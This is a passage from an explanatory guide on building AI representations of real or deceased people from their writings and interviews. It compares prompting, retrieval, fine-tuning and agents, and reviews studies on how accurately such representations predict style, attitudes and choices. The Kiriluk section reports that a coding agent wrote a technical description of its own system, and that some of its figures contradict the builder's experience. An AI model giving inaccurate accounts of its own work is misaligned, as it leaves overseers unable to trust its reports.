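In the long-prompt method, the whole mindfile goes into the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it writes its reply. A fact that matches no particular question, such as the baker's bluntness about money, can therefore still affect any answer. The mindfile also stays in plain text files. If the representation gives the wrong year for the roof collapse, the baker's son can correct the line in the file and ask again, and he can later move the same files to another company's model.

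But the model has to process the whole prompt for every answer, which makes long prompts expensive. Turchin and Sitelew put the cost of a million-token prompt at about one dollar per answer in 2024. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 English words. In November 2025, Turchin's project site, OpenSideloading, gave an estimate of around ten dollars per answer for some setups on strong commercial models. Models of 2024 also used the beginning of a long prompt better than the rest, which is another reason to list the facts in order of importance.

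Retrieval avoids most of this cost. Software cuts the mindfile into passages, called chunks, and turns each one into a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the son's question and adds only the closest chunks to the prompt, so the mindfile can be any size. But the search finds passages that resemble the question, which are not always the ones that matter. If the son asks about selling the house, it will probably find the 1998 letter to the earlier buyer. It may well miss a letter about the bad loan that made her cautious for twenty years, because that letter never mentions a house. This is why the core facts belong in every prompt.

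In fine-tuning, the builder turns the mindfile into pairs of requests and the person's own replies, then trains the model until it produces similar replies. This can capture habits of phrasing that nobody could write down as rules. Turchin and Sitelew rejected fine-tuning because it costs more, it ties the person to one company's model, and in 2024 companies usually made customers wait a year or two to fine-tune their best models. Also, nobody can read the trained weights to see what the model has learned about the person, so a family that finds a false memory has no line of text to delete. Studies in which acquaintances judged the results differ on how much fine-tuning improves on the other methods.

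An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, keeps files between the calls and can act without waiting for a question. It is attractive mainly because it can save what the son tells it and use that in later conversations. But these new memories record the program's conversations rather than the baker's life, and the program selects what to save. If it invents a wedding in one conversation and saves it, the wedding will be in its records for the next.

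For the baker, a sensible start is a prompt containing her core facts and best interviews, plus retrieval for her letters and messages. Fine-tuning is worth adding if she left a lot of writing and her son cares how she sounds. A growing memory is worth adding only if he plans to talk to the program often.

### Turchin's sideload, 2024

Turchin's model of himself is the best-documented example of the long-prompt method. The language models he used are long out of date, but later builders have kept much of his four-part layout.

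The first is a set of general instructions, which Turchin calls the prompt-loader and compares to an operating system, because it should work for any person. It tells the model that it is a superintelligence simulating someone, and gives about 30 rules on where to look for facts and how to interpret them. Before replying, the model has to list the relevant facts and choose the most important. The reply has several streams, with the character's private thoughts in round brackets, his actions in square brackets and his surroundings in curly ones. The loader ends by setting the scene, in which Turchin is at home in Moscow after breakfast, answering a friend's messages. He chose an ordinary day because, when he told the model that it had just been resurrected, it produced science-fiction clichés and the situation obscured the personality.

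The second part is the facts file, which had grown to about 300,000 tokens by the summer of 2024. The first 400 facts form the core of the personality. The file then gives a list of words Turchin never uses, samples of his unedited thoughts, short portraits of his friends and relatives, and a timeline of his life. The third part is the memory file, about 800,000 tokens, mostly diaries. He advises tagging each memory with a date and place, because models are poor at working these out. The fourth is the style file, a collection of his chat logs.

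Together the facts and memories came to 1.1 million tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take all of it, but Turchin found that model less intelligent. He got his best results from Anthropic's Claude models, even though their 200,000-token limit forced him to shorten the facts file and leave out the memories.

He improved the sideload by repeating the same steps:

1. He asked it standard questions about his kindergarten, school, university, friends and particular years, then some random ones, and showed difficult answers to a friend.
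2. When a fact was wrong, he added facts to the file.
3. When the tone was wrong, he added a style sample or a rule, which could be as blunt as "be less rude" or "increase kindness threefold".
4. When the reply had the wrong form, he repaired the general instructions.
5. He also tried restarting the model or switching to another, since even an identical prompt could give very different results from one run to the next.

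He made several dozen versions this way, and most of the improvement came in about a month. The resulting version scored 70 percent for facts and 20 percent for style. He tested its capacity for original insight by asking for an interesting tweet, and rated it at nearly zero. The tweets were usually banal, and nobody responded when he posted them.

These figures are one man's estimates of how well a program resembles him. For style, he marked each answer as "me" or "not me", a judgement he says tires quickly, and he showed samples to only two friends. The 70 percent is probably too high, because whenever the sideload failed a question he added the missing facts, so the file improved most on the questions he was using to test it. A cousin who asked about something else would probably have got worse answers. The low score for style is more informative, because it stayed low after the same month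 of corrections.

### The Illinois system

Wellyanto and colleagues built their program to chat live with the lead author's friends, so it had to answer in seconds. They relied mainly on retrieval. Software cut the message archive into chunks of 500 tokens and, for each new chat message, retrieved the 50 chunks closest in meaning to the conversation so far. The program added these to a fixed text, for a total of about 31,000 tokens.

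| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,500 | 5% |
| The current chat: topic, time left, messages so far | 130 | under 1% |
| Personality scores, put into words | 400 | 1% |
| Profile of his writing style | 600 | 2% |
| Autobiography | 3,300 | 11% |
| Retrieved messages | 25,000 | 81% |

Four fifths of the prompt was raw conversation, and only a small part described the man. The team chose 500 and 50 without trying other values, so other builders have no particular reason to copy them.

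Some of the instructions were meant to suppress the model's usual manner. One line read "You are not a helpful assistant, and you are not knowledgeable about everything." Others banned bullet points, repeated messages and any biographical fact that was not in the autobiography or the messages. The prompt asked the model to imitate a person in a conversation, without mentioning deception or a game to win.

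Each reply from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 3.9 cents, about a twenty-fifth of what Turchin paid when he filled a million-token prompt. Searching took about one second and writing the reply took about eleven. The program then displayed the reply at a human typing speed, which brought the total to about 25 seconds. The human players' median reply time was 26 seconds. None of the friends who suspected an AI gave its timing as the reason.

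Google has since retired the model and the archive no longer exists, so the prompt template is the only part that others can reuse.

### The model of Igor Kiriluk, 2026

Igor Kiriluk, a Russian researcher and transhumanist, died suddenly in September 2022, so he could not correct his own sideload, as Turchin could, or write his own style profile, as the Illinois author could. In January 2026 a member of the same circle started building a model of him, with his mother's permission and help. The mindfile came to about 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens. Half of it was private messages and a third was scientific publications, and his mother added memories, recordings and photographs. Kiriluk never kept a diary, so the file has little about what he thought in private.

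The builder wanted an agent instead of a chatbot that waits for questions, and told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to role-play Kiriluk as an agent. A long series of corrections followed. Claude Code designed most of the resulting software, and the builder admits to being surprised by half of it. Claude Code also wrote the technical description, so it should be read with more caution than an engineer's account.

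According to that description, each reply goes through 25 steps. The program loads its memories and the relevant parts of the mindfile, then works out Kiriluk's situation, mood, physical sensations and thoughts. It places him in a virtual garden with twenty zones and a ginger cat, which his mother had asked for, and decides whether he feels like answering at all. If he does, Claude Sonnet then plans the reply, Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafts it, and Claude edits the draft to remove signs of machine writing. A third model makes a picture of Kiriluk in the garden. This division of labour came from trial and error, because Claude's text was too tidy for Kiriluk and Gemini's drifted away from his character.

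The program saves every conversation to its memory and maintains a 903-line list of established facts, which it loads before the mindfile so that newer information takes precedence. The list was added to fix a bug. When people told the model that one of Kiriluk's articles had come out months ago, it would accept the correction but treat the article as unfinished in a later conversation. The program also restarts itself every half hour to decide what to do next.

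Some of the technical description cannot be right. According to it, Gemini receives the full mindfile in a call of 150,000 to 200,000 characters, but the mindfile's stated size of 4.2 megabytes is many times too large for that. It lists 15 to 30 seconds for a full reply, but the builder reports three to five minutes. It also lists 22 days without a full crash, while the builder says that somebody has to correct errors by hand every day. Even with these corrections, the model often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD.

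The praise for the system comes from friends who knew what they were talking to and had hoped it would work. Kiriluk's closest friend, who had dreamed about such a model just before the work began, found the style, slang and interests highly accurate, and the builder reports that a few close friends "feel him". Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religion or their views on consciousness, according to the builder. Neither reaction measures accuracy. The project does show that one person with a coding agent can now build and run such a system for roughly $110 to $120 a month, if somebody is willing to look after it every day.

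### How the failures show

These builds went wrong in similar ways. In the baker's case, the typical failures would look like this.

| Failure | What her son would notice |
|---|---|
| Slipping into the assistant's voice | He asks whether to sell, and gets a balanced overview of factors to consider |
| Stereotyping | She turns into a cosy village grandmother who calls everyone "dear", which she never did |
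| Lists instead of talk | She describes a family Christmas in five bullet points |
| Reciting facts | He asks how she is, and she brings up the roof, the loan and the rye bread |
| Knowing too much | She explains contract law, or recalls every summer since 1960 without a pause |
| Overdoing the style | Her favourite expression turns up in every message |
| Agreeing too readily | He insults her bread and she lets it pass |

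Turchin and Sitelew describe the first five. Their sideload dropped the personality most often on complex questions, where it also showed knowledge that Turchin doesn't have. Instructions reduced its stereotyping of him but did not eliminate it. Its jokes were absurd or flat.

Reciting facts is a subtler fault, because every sentence may be true. The model searches the mindfile like a database instead of working out what sort of person the facts describe and answering as that person. Turchin and Sitelew suspect that when this happens, the software is often using retrieval while the builder thinks it is reading the whole file. They mark many of their entries as rules that always apply, so that "she never lets a guest pay" affects how the simulated person behaves in a café, rather than only coming up as a remark.

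A sideload can also show too much self-knowledge. Turchin's sideload produced an explanation of how his interest in transhumanism followed from events in kindergarten. He found it convincing but had never thought of it himself. A person needs time to search their own memory and will miss things, but a program with the whole file in its prompt does not.

The last two failures come from the Illinois study, in which 20 friends of the lead author chatted with an imitation of him. They noticed that it used too many emojis, opened with "Yo bruh" three times, and said his usual "let's gooooo" far too early in the conversation. The program had learned his habits but not when he uses them. When one friend called the imitation incompetent, it did not react, and the friend thought the real man would have pushed back. The prompt may have partly caused this, since an instruction to stay on topic discourages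 quarrels. The model also repeated itself even though the prompt forbade it.

The ban on invented facts worked better. The program seldom made anything up, but it also rarely used the facts it had. In one chat that included both the program and the real author, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been for a bachelor party, and the program did not follow up on it. Caution about facts makes a representation safer but vaguer, and vagueness helped reveal that this one was a program.

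The Kiriluk system limits repetition through code instead of instructions to the model. Once the program has mentioned his blood sugar, for example, it cannot return to the subject for 25 messages. This is crude, but it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

### Why the assistant keeps coming back

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, offers a possible explanation. It says a language model is like an author, and the assistant that people talk to is like one of the author's characters. The model is first trained to predict text by all kinds of writers. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs some model of Obama, and to continue a story, it needs to work out what the people in it want. It therefore learns to write many characters. The company then trains it on dialogues in which one character, the Assistant, gives helpful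 answers. On this account, the second stage mostly refines that character and makes it the default.

To play the baker, such a model has to set aside the Assistant, the character it has practised most, and work from a few hundred pages of notes. When the notes give no guidance, the Assistant's reply may be the more probable continuation. This account also fits stereotyping, since the model would fill gaps in the notes with the women in its training text who most resemble her. It fits replies that show too much knowledge as well, because the model, like an author, knows more than its character and has to hide it.

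Some evidence supports the general picture. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. The direction exists before the second stage of training, when it represents helpful professionals. Pushing a model away from the Assistant along this direction made it lose track of being an AI assistant, and emotional conversations could cause a similar drift without a push. Conversations with a representation of a dead parent are likely to be emotional. However, drifting away from the Assistant does not bring the model closer to the baker, and it may become some third character.

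After researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues propose that training a model on an answer makes it more like whoever would give that answer. If they are right, fine-tuning on the baker's letters from 1975 could make the model respond as if it were 1975, and fine-tuning mainly on her quarrels with suppliers could make it quarrel with her grandchildren.

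All this remains a hypothesis. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they wrote about AI assistants, not copies of real people. A simpler explanation could account for some of the failures. Companies reward models for tidy, thorough answers, and that tendency is hard to remove. Researchers could compare the explanations by running the same mindfile on a model from before and after the second stage. Turchin considered using a model from before that stage, usually called a base model, but in 2024 he could hardly find a powerful one that accepted long prompts.

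### Imitating how one person writes

Models have improved a lot since Turchin gave his sideload 20 percent for style, but prompting is still a poor way to make them write like a particular ordinary person. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, gave each model three of a person's reviews, and asked for a new one about a different kind of product.

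They scored the imitations with software that measures how far apart two texts are in style. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation succeeded if it came within about 0.26 of the person's real reviews. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5 percent. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never did. The standard GPT-5.2's imitations were on average 0.45 from the person's real reviews, farther than the average distance between reviews by two different people.

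Gemini succeeded mostly by copying. The reviewers repeated 58 sentences word for word between the two halves of their own reviews. Gemini copied 743 sentences from the samples it had seen, and still copied 690 when the prompt strongly forbade it. In one case it reused a joke about a bad appliance and changed only the brand. A representation that copied like this would sound right to the baker's son until he recognised the letter it was copying from.

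Gupta and Ishihara also found that models came closest to people whose samples resembled one another. This favors choosing the baker's style samples from one setting, such as her letters to her sister, if the program will talk to her family. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of more than 400 everyday writers, reports a similar pattern. Models could partly imitate people's news writing and emails but struggled with the looser writing in blogs and forums. Most of the writing a family has will be of this looser kind.

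These results are compatible with Arefin and Hammad's finding that judges could not tell imitated tweets from real ones. A tweet gives a judge little evidence, and software trained to tell authors apart, reading some 700 words, is much harder to fool than a human reader. Which result matters depends on who will be talking to the representation. A son who has read his mother's letters for forty years is probably harder to fool than the judges but easier to fool than the software.

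Fine-tuning gives much better results, at least for professional writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The models and the writers wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both were given the same 20 sample passages, description of the author's style and outline of the new passage. Readers then compared a passage from each with the original, without knowing which was the model's, and chose the one that better captured the author.

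When the models had only the brief, readers with creative-writing training chose the machine's version about three times in ten, and ordinary college-educated readers chose it about half the time. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe the content of each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the passage. They kept the test passages out of the training data. After fine-tuning, readers with creative-writing training chose the machine's version 74 percent of the time, and the other readers chose it 80 percent of the time. An AI detector caught 97 percent of the prompted passages but 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Little of the fine-tuned text overlapped with the originals, so the models were not copying the way Gemini did.

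A related study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), found the same reversal among expert writers who acted as readers. When they learned that they had preferred the machine's writing, many of them began to see the value of writing in the process rather than the text.

Encouragingly for a representation, fine-tuning removed the clichés by which trained readers had recognised machine-written text. It seems to weaken the assistant's voice in a way that instructions do not. The median cost was only $81 per author, and imitations of authors with longer collected works were no better than imitations of those with shorter ones. We can infer little about the baker from this, however, because even the shorter collections consisted of published books.

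The study also compared one imitator with another, and did not test whether readers could tell the fine-tuned model from Han Kang herself. More importantly, the brief specified each passage's content, so the model had to supply only the style. A version of GPT-4o trained on the baker's letters might phrase a refusal just as she would, but it would still need a way to predict whether she would refuse. A builder could have a stronger model predict that from facts about her and her past decisions, and use the fine-tuned model only to put the answer into her words. The Kiriluk system divides the work similarly, though without fine-tuning.

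### Adding a voice and a face

Speech software can reproduce a person's voice from recordings and read the language model's text aloud. Other software can animate a photograph or video likeness so that the lips match the words. Families can buy this as a service. HereAfter AI turns interviews and photographs into a chatbot that speaks in the person's voice, and 2wai offers animated avatars that chat in real time. StoryFile starts from answers that the person recorded on video, which reduces the risk that it makes things up.

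A voice or a face gives the model no more information about the person, but it can make a poor model much more convincing. If the son hears "sell it" in his mother's voice, with her accent and her pause before bad news, he will find it harder to remember that she never considered the offer. This is a judgement, not a measured effect, but it is reason enough to test a representation in writing first and add the voice only once its answers are good.

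Speech can also make the answers worse. People expect a spoken reply within a second or two, so Kiriluk's model, which takes three to five minutes, and the Illinois system, which takes 25 seconds, are both too slow for conversation. A builder who wants live speech has to choose a faster model, a shorter prompt or fewer checks, and the program may then answer less like the baker even though its voice makes it sound more like her.

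## Testing predicted attitudes, personality and choices

If a reply sounds like the baker, that is weak evidence that she would have given it. While she is alive and willing, the builder can simply ask her. The test has four steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers appear nowhere in the mindfile.
2. Have the baker answer them, then have the representation answer them without access to her answers.
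3. Ask her the same questions again a few weeks later.
4. Compare the representation's score with how often she repeated her own answers, and with how often someone could have matched them while knowing nothing about her.

The third step is needed because people are inconsistent. The baker may tick "about right" for highway spending in June and "too little" in July without having thought about highways in between. The share of answers she repeats is her self-consistency, which researchers usually treat as the ceiling for a representation's score. The fourth step also needs a baseline, the score of a method that uses little or no personal information. The usual method predicts the most common answer for everybody.

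Let $a$ be the representation's accuracy, $r$ the person's self-consistency and $b$ the baseline. Two summary figures are then possible:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{a}{r}, \qquad \text{gap closed} = \frac{a-b}{r-b}$$

Studies nearly always report normalised accuracy as their main result, which ignores the baseline. The gap closed is zero for a method that uses no data about the person, so it better measures what the personal data added.

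A very good representation could match the baker's answers more often than she repeats them herself, so self-consistency is not a strict upper limit. Suppose her answer to some question is partly random, and she says yes four times in five. Two of her answers will agree 68 percent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but a program that always says yes will match her 80 percent of the time. Averaged over whole questionnaires, the systems described below have not exceeded people's self-consistency.

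### A thousand Americans, interviewed and simulated

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind. The Stanford-led team first built its representations with GPT-4o. By November 2026 it had rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, added many checks and retitled the paper.

The 1,052 participants each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project. The interviewer began by asking for the person's life story and improvised about 80 follow-up questions per interview. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey about politics, religion, work and family. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five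 psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Each representation is a prompt that contains the person's data and up to four questions, with an instruction to answer exactly as this person would. The team removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview, which left 150. A representation scored a point only if it chose the same option the person had chosen. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy column with the formulas above.

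| What the model had | Same answer as the person | Normalised accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 84% | 39% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 86% | 47% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
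| The full interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, model fine-tuned | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

With both interview and survey data, the representation scores 72.8, which is 92 percent of people's own consistency (72.8 / 79.5). A baseline that gives everyone the same 150 answers scores 59.3, which is already 75 percent (59.3 / 79.5). The interview and survey together close 67 percent of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency ((72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)).

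The figure of 85 percent that news stories and company pitches often quote is a ratio from the 2024 version. GPT-4o working from interviews matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers, and participants repeated 81.25 percent of their own, which gives 0.85. The figure is not the share of answers the program got right, or a measure of how much of a person it captured. In the same version, GPT-4o working from five demographic facts scored 0.71 on this ratio. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews plus surveys from a later revision.

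In the table, the short self-description was almost useless, even though participants wrote it themselves and included their background and personality. A fifth of the interview kept most of the benefit, but that fifth was a random selection of questions and answers from the whole conversation, so it still covered work, family, politics and faith. A 24-minute interview with the baker about only her childhood would probably do worse.

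The summary lost very little, which suggests that the model relied on what people told the interviewer and hardly at all on their phrasing. A builder can therefore compress the transcripts to predict opinions, but should keep the originals to reproduce style.

Park and colleagues also found that the interview explicitly contains the answer to about one question in ten, and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work. Interviews were better for predicting facts about people's lives and how they see themselves, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes on subjects such as gender roles and confidence in institutions. Using both gave better predictions than either alone in every part of the survey.

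So questionnaires should make up more of the mindfile than the earlier evidence suggested. The builder can put half the answers into it and save the rest for testing, but should divide them by topic. Otherwise the baker's view of sex before marriage may be in the mindfile while her view of teenage sex is in the test, and the representation's score will be too high. The Stanford survey condition has this weakness, since it withheld only the few questions the model was answering at that moment.

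### What a statistical model can do with the same answers

Conventional classifiers can also predict survey answers. Park and colleagues trained one for each question on about 840 other participants, using their remaining survey answers, personality items and demographics. These classifiers matched 72.6 percent of answers, practically the same share as Claude matched when given both the interview and the survey.

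The fine-tuned model in the table was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model much smaller than Claude. It, too, had trained on other participants' answers to the test questions. It scored 69.0 percent without fine-tuning and 62.2 percent when fine-tuned with demographics alone. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it to turn personal data into answers on this survey, but its score still depended on having that data.

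For the baker's family, 72.8 is the more relevant number, because nobody has 840 other people's answers about whether she should sell her house to this particular developer. The main advantage of a prompted language model over the classifier is that it needs no such examples. The classifier needed about 200 people's answers per question to match the interview representation.

The ceiling, participants' consistency over two weeks, was higher for 108 of 131 questions than reliability estimates from people who answered the General Social Survey three times over four years. This makes the ceiling demanding, perhaps partly because participants remembered their earlier answers. When the same predictions are scored against the second round of answers, accuracy with both kinds of data falls from 72.8 to 70.7 percent, so some of the original score must have reflected how people felt on the day they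 filled in the first survey.

When run twice, the representations gave the same survey answer about 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the people they copied. They therefore understated how much a person's answers vary.

### Personality, and two ways of measuring correlation

For the personality questionnaire, researchers usually report a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in pattern. They can calculate it in two quite different ways. Here are three invented people's ratings of themselves from 1 to 7, next to those of a program that gives everybody the same ratings.

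| | Honesty matters to me | I enjoy big parties | I worry a lot | Correlation with the program, across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baker | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Her sister | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Her son | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.88 |
| The program, for all three | 7 | 3 | 4 | |

A correlation across questions measures whether the program's ratings for one person are high where that person's own ratings are high. The program does extremely well on this because nearly everyone rates honesty above parties. A correlation across people takes one question at a time and measures whether the program gives higher ratings to people who rate themselves higher. Here the program fails completely, since it cannot tell that the son likes parties more than his mother does. A family wants a representation of the baker, not of her sister, so the correlation across people is the relevant one.

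In Park and colleagues' study, the representations that used interviews had a correlation of 0.83 with their originals across the five traits of the Big Five, the standard personality scheme. When people repeated the test themselves, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. When the correlations were calculated across people instead of across traits, the figures were 0.56 for the representations and 0.86 for people's own repeats. The representation that used only demographics still reached 0.73 across traits, although its average error was 0.65 on the five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample average.

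The errors are less encouraging. People differed from their own earlier trait scores by 0.30 on average. Interviews alone reduced the representation's error from 0.65 to 0.57, survey answers alone to 0.49, and the two together to 0.47, about halfway to 0.30. Interviews and surveys were equally good at showing which of a person's traits were high and which low, but interviews were worse at showing how high or low. This may be because survey answers show how someone uses a rating scale, such as whether she ever ticks "strongly agree". An average can also hide large errors for unusual people, as Di Cursi and colleagues found with Facebook posts.

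### Games with real money

The games are the part of the study closest to actual choices. In the dictator game, a participant decides how much of $5 to give to a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends part of $3 to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In the public goods game, four people can contribute to a common pot that doubles and is then split equally, so each is tempted to let the others contribute. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can earn more by betraying the other.

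Personal data didn't help the representations predict people's choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 whatever data they had. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices in a second round differed from their first by 0.21. Within each game, the correlation across people between predicted and actual choices was 0.11 for interview representations, compared with 0.44 between participants' own two rounds. The fine-tuned model had a lower error of 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting nearly the same choices for everyone.

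The model seems to have fallen back on its default choices. Without any personal data, Claude sent half its money in the trust game, put half into the common pot and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Real participants sent 68 percent, contributed 74 percent and cooperated 64 percent of the time. With interviews and surveys, Claude cooperated about 70 percent of the time but still sent and contributed close to half. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview reveals the values people express, but not how well they keep to them when money or reputation is at stake.

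Five small games are a narrow test, and people were not very consistent in them either. The result is still directly relevant to the baker's house, because her son wants to know what she would do when being generous means giving something up, and her account of herself may be a poor guide to that. This is a further reason to record her past decisions along with what she gave up for each.

### Opinions that fit together too well

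Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, or ways in which the simulated population differed from the real one. With interviews and surveys, the median distortion was 53.5 percent smaller than with demographics alone, though none disappeared.

Some of these also matter for a single representation. The average correlation between people's political and social attitudes and their ideology, ignoring direction, was 0.26. It was 0.57 for representations with only demographics and 0.38 for those with both kinds of data, so the model makes people's politics more coherent than they are. If the baker votes for a conservative party but wants more money for the town's bus service, the model is likely to miss that exception. The representations' answers also had only 87 percent of the real spread, so people with strong or odd views seemed milder than they are.

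The experiments exposed the opposite problem. One tested whether people are more interested in assigning blame when they read that a nursing home employee switched patients' medications on purpose rather than by accident. Both humans and representations showed the effect, but it was about twice as large in the representations. Over all five experiments, representations with both kinds of data exaggerated the effect by a median factor of 4.9. A representation may therefore overreact when someone changes one detail in a question. If the son adds that the developer is a pleasant young man, the simulated baker might change her answer more than the real baker would have.

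Better data has improved predictions more than better models have. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised survey accuracy by about four percentage points, whereas replacing demographic data with an interview raised it by nine. Once the researchers corrected for random variation in the answers, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey, so GPT-4o's lower score came mostly from its inconsistent answers.

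### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much more negative conclusion. The team, based mainly at Columbia University, prompted GPT-4.1 with the 500-odd survey answers per person mentioned earlier, which covered demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. It then invited the real people back for 19 new studies and gave their representations the same tasks. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how people feel about hiring algorithms, whether they would share a news article and how they judge luxury goods.

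Accuracy here measures how close the two answers are, rather than whether they match exactly. The researchers divided the distance between the answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If the baker answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her representation answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
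| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from what the model had already learned about how people generally answer. Giving it more than 500 of a person's answers raised accuracy by 0.014, and the advantage over giving it 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. Correlation improved more, from 0.145 to 0.197, but that is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise either figure much, and the highest correlation was 0.232.

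Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Representations that use only demographics might answer 3 for both, while those that use all the data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one, but the second pair correctly shows which person feels less in control. That is useful to a social scientist who wants to know which customers are likelier to buy, but not to someone who wants the baker's own answer.

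An earlier test on the same dataset had made the representations look much better than the 19 studies did. They scored 71.7 percent on held-back questions from the original surveys, or 87.7 percent of people's own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which cites both this figure and the Stanford one, argues that predicting held-back answers does not establish how many real respondents a researcher could do without, and the Columbia results support this.

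### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about measures. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team correlated across questions, whereas their own study correlated across people. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the current version of the Stanford study reports both correlations. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was 0.57 for interviews and 0.64 for interviews plus surveys. These estimates correct for the coarseness of the answer options, which raises them somewhat, but they are still about three times the Columbia average.

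The models differ too, but neither team found that changing the model made a large difference.

The tasks probably matter most. A two-hour conversation about someone's life, work, faith and politics contains a lot that is relevant to a survey on the same topics. Personality scores and reasoning tests are much less relevant to privacy settings or the creativity of a new product idea. The economic games support this reading, since the Stanford representations had little relevant material for them and their correlation was 0.11, below the Columbia average. Survey answers alone also worked well in the Stanford study when the new questions resembled the old ones, so the interview format itself is unlikely to explain the study's success.

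Besides reporting low scores, Peng and colleagues described five systematic ways in which their representations distorted people. Park and colleagues tested their own representations for the same five distortions. The Stanford figures in this table are for interviews and surveys combined.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Answers lay closer to those of a model with no personal data (average distance 0.175) than to the person's (0.252) | Answers agreed with the person's 73% of the time and with those of a model without personal data 64% |
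| Stereotyping | Answers lay even closer to those of a model with only demographics (0.132) | Answers agreed with the person's 73% of the time and with the demographic prediction 69% |
| Uneven accuracy across groups | Better for people with more education, higher income and moderate politics | Gaps by education and income no larger than those in people's own consistency; the gap by religious attendance grew |
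| Ideological bias | More trusting of people and friendlier to technology than the originals | No party-political lean, but still more trusting of people |
| Excessive rationality | Near-perfect factual knowledge and few typical errors of judgement | No improvement in the economic games |

The Stanford reply is convincing on individuality. When a representation with both kinds of data departed from the answer the model would give for anybody, it matched the person 67 percent of the time, so its departures were not random. The reply is weaker on stereotyping, because the margin over the demographic prediction was only 3.6 points and representations with the interview alone leaned slightly towards the stereotype. The Stanford team has not tested its representations on the 19 Columbia studies, so nobody knows whether an interview would have improved the results there.

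Three of the Stanford researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, though the study's design, data collection and first analysis came before the company. The Columbia data are public, but the Stanford interviews are justifiably withheld because they are full of details about participants' private lives. This makes the Stanford results harder for others to check.

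*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also found this excessive rationality. On two marketing tasks and with two models, the representations' reasons were more deliberate than those of the people they represented.

### The part of a person that personality doesn't predict

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer the clearest account of what the representations miss. They reanalysed four public datasets, including both of Columbia's. Their idea is to split each answer into parts. If $y_{pq}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $q$, then

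$$y_{pq} = m_q + g_p + h_{pq} + \varepsilon_{pq}$$

Here $m_q$ is the average answer to the question, $g_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, $h_{pq}$ is the person's stable peculiarity on this one question, and $\varepsilon_{pq}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose people rate raisin bread 5 out of 7 on average. The baker rates most foods a little above average, but she can't stand raisins, so her $h$ for this question is negative and she gives the bread a 2.

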